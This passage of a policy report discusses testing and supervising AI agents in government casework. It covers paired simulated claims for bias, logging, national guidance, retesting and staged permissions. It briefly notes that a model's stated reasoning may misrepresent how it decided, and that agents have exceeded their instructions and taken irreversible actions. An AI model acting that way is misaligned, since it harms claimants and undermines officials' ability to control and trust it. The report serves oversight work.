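The housing department could, for example, give its agent thousands of invented claims, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's country of birth, and compare the results. Journalists ran a similar test of Rotterdam's model by changing everyone's recorded gender. Such a test would be hard to run on caseworkers, who get tired and might notice the repetition.

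Simulation also gets around the shortage of cases that makes live trials difficult for small agencies. Suppose the agent wrongly puts 5% of claims from Canadian-born applicants and 6% of claims from immigrants in the slow queue. A simple comparison of two separate groups would need about 8,000 claims from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small town might wait many years for that many real claims, but could simulate them cheaply.

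This argument is strong for faults that testers already know to look for. But invented claims tend to be tidier than real ones and may leave out the complications that confuse an agent, such as a bank account shared with a relative. Amsterdam's model looked fair in tests on old applications but showed a different bias once the city used it on new ones.

Logs can also leave out what a reviewer needs. The Canadian guide recommends logging which tool the agent used, when, the type of input and the outcome. For privacy, it recommends recording the actual values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires them. A log could therefore show that the agent looked up a claimant's income without showing the figure it used. *Whole of AI lifecycle*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, suggests capturing the model's written reasoning as well, but that reasoning doesn't always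 accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

An agent's errors are also more uniform than those of caseworkers. If one of 100 caseworkers misunderstands a rule, about 1% of claims are at risk. An agent that misunderstands the rule may get it wrong in every claim where the rule matters. That makes the fault easier to find in a sample, but more people suffer before somebody looks. A department that tests regularly could probably supervise an agent better than a large office of caseworkers, but one that doesn't test would be safer with caseworkers. Even a test that takes little effort can go unused, as Rotterdam's did.

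### Official guidance on agents

Governments have begun to write guidance on agents, but *Governing with agentic AI* (members of the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) argues that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep the systems safe. Singapore issued an early framework, which its Ministry of Digital Development and Information presents as recommendations to organisations in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May update added case studies and advice on teams of agents, agents from outside suppliers and people's tendency to trust automated results too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The original framework, in a copy on compliancehub.wiki (2026), includes advice to audit whether human oversight still works.

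Australia's standard, published on June 4, 2026, is more detailed. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* requires agencies to test how AI agents respond to unexpected inputs and to check whether the agents choose the right tool and give it accurate information.

| Government and document | Status | Before launch | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore:** framework for agents, January 2026, updated in May | Recommendations | Test whether the agent completes tasks accurately, follows policy and uses tools properly | Audit whether human oversight still works |
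| **Australia:** addendum to the AI technical standard, June 2026 | Some criteria say "must", others "should" | Test with unexpected inputs; check the choice and use of tools | Monitor continuously; review and revalidate periodically |
| **Canada:** guide on agents, May 2026 | Advice, alongside the binding directive | Test with unusual cases and hostile inputs | Keep logs; have experts repeat some tasks by hand; reassess after specified changes |
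| **United States:** M-25-21, April 2025 | Binding on agencies; covers AI in general | Test high-impact uses and complete an impact assessment | Monitor for changes; reassess after significant modifications |
| **United Kingdom:** plan for the GOV.UK agent, August 2025 | Plan for one project | Evaluate each stage before starting the next | No detail in the announcement |

The UK's wider plans for 2026 included an advisory panel, an interactive ethics framework and new advice on buying AI, according to the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption*.

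Canada and Australia both want a named person to be accountable for what an agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a responsible public official couldn't approve an agent unless its authority was limited and could be revoked. Published incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions, so an official couldn't plausibly call such harm unforeseeable. The paper also promotes its own technical scheme for registering and controlling agents, but the argument about foreseeable harm doesn't depend on it.

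None of this guidance comes with evidence that it catches faults. Australia may provide some of the first such evidence, because the remaining compulsory parts of its general AI policy take effect in December 2026 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026), six months after the standard for agents.

### Retesting, staged permissions and incident reports

Agencies could hardly keep up with a rule requiring a full reassessment after every model change, although it would be the safest rule in theory. A Canadian peer review alone may take one to three months, and suppliers can release new models faster than that. Agencies might respond by keeping old models that make more mistakes, or by deciding that an update doesn't count as a change.

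A more practical rule would require a short, fixed test before every switch to a new model, and a full reassessment only if the results got worse by more than an agreed amount. The housing department could keep 1,000 past cases with known correct answers. If the old model got 20 wrong and the new one 40, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred, so the department should hold the update back and investigate. The contract would have to let it keep using the old model in the meantime. GAO notes that American procurement guidance already advises agencies to use test data that the vendor can't see. This makes it harder for a vendor to tune a model to the test.

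Granting permissions in stages would limit the harm from faults that the test missed. The Canadian guide recommends starting in a controlled environment and expanding gradually. The housing agent might begin by reading files and drafting letters, then send routine requests for documents with an officer's approval, and later send them without it. The department might never let it stop a payment. Each expansion may look too small to need another assessment. The guide lists a change in permissions as a reason to reassess, and a department should do so even when it gives the agent only one new tool.

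Incident reports would help agencies avoid faults that other agencies have already found. GAO found that none of the four agencies it examined was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool for detecting suicidal thoughts in survey responses because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The department didn't record what it had learned, although it was buying other AI for suicide prevention. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

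Such reports could matter more for agents than they did for welfare scores. Rotterdam had its own model, so a fault in it affected only Rotterdam. But GSA has agreements that make models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic available across the federal government, so a fault in one update could affect many agencies at once. If a report included the model version and the agent's permissions, other agencies could work out whether they needed to check their own systems.
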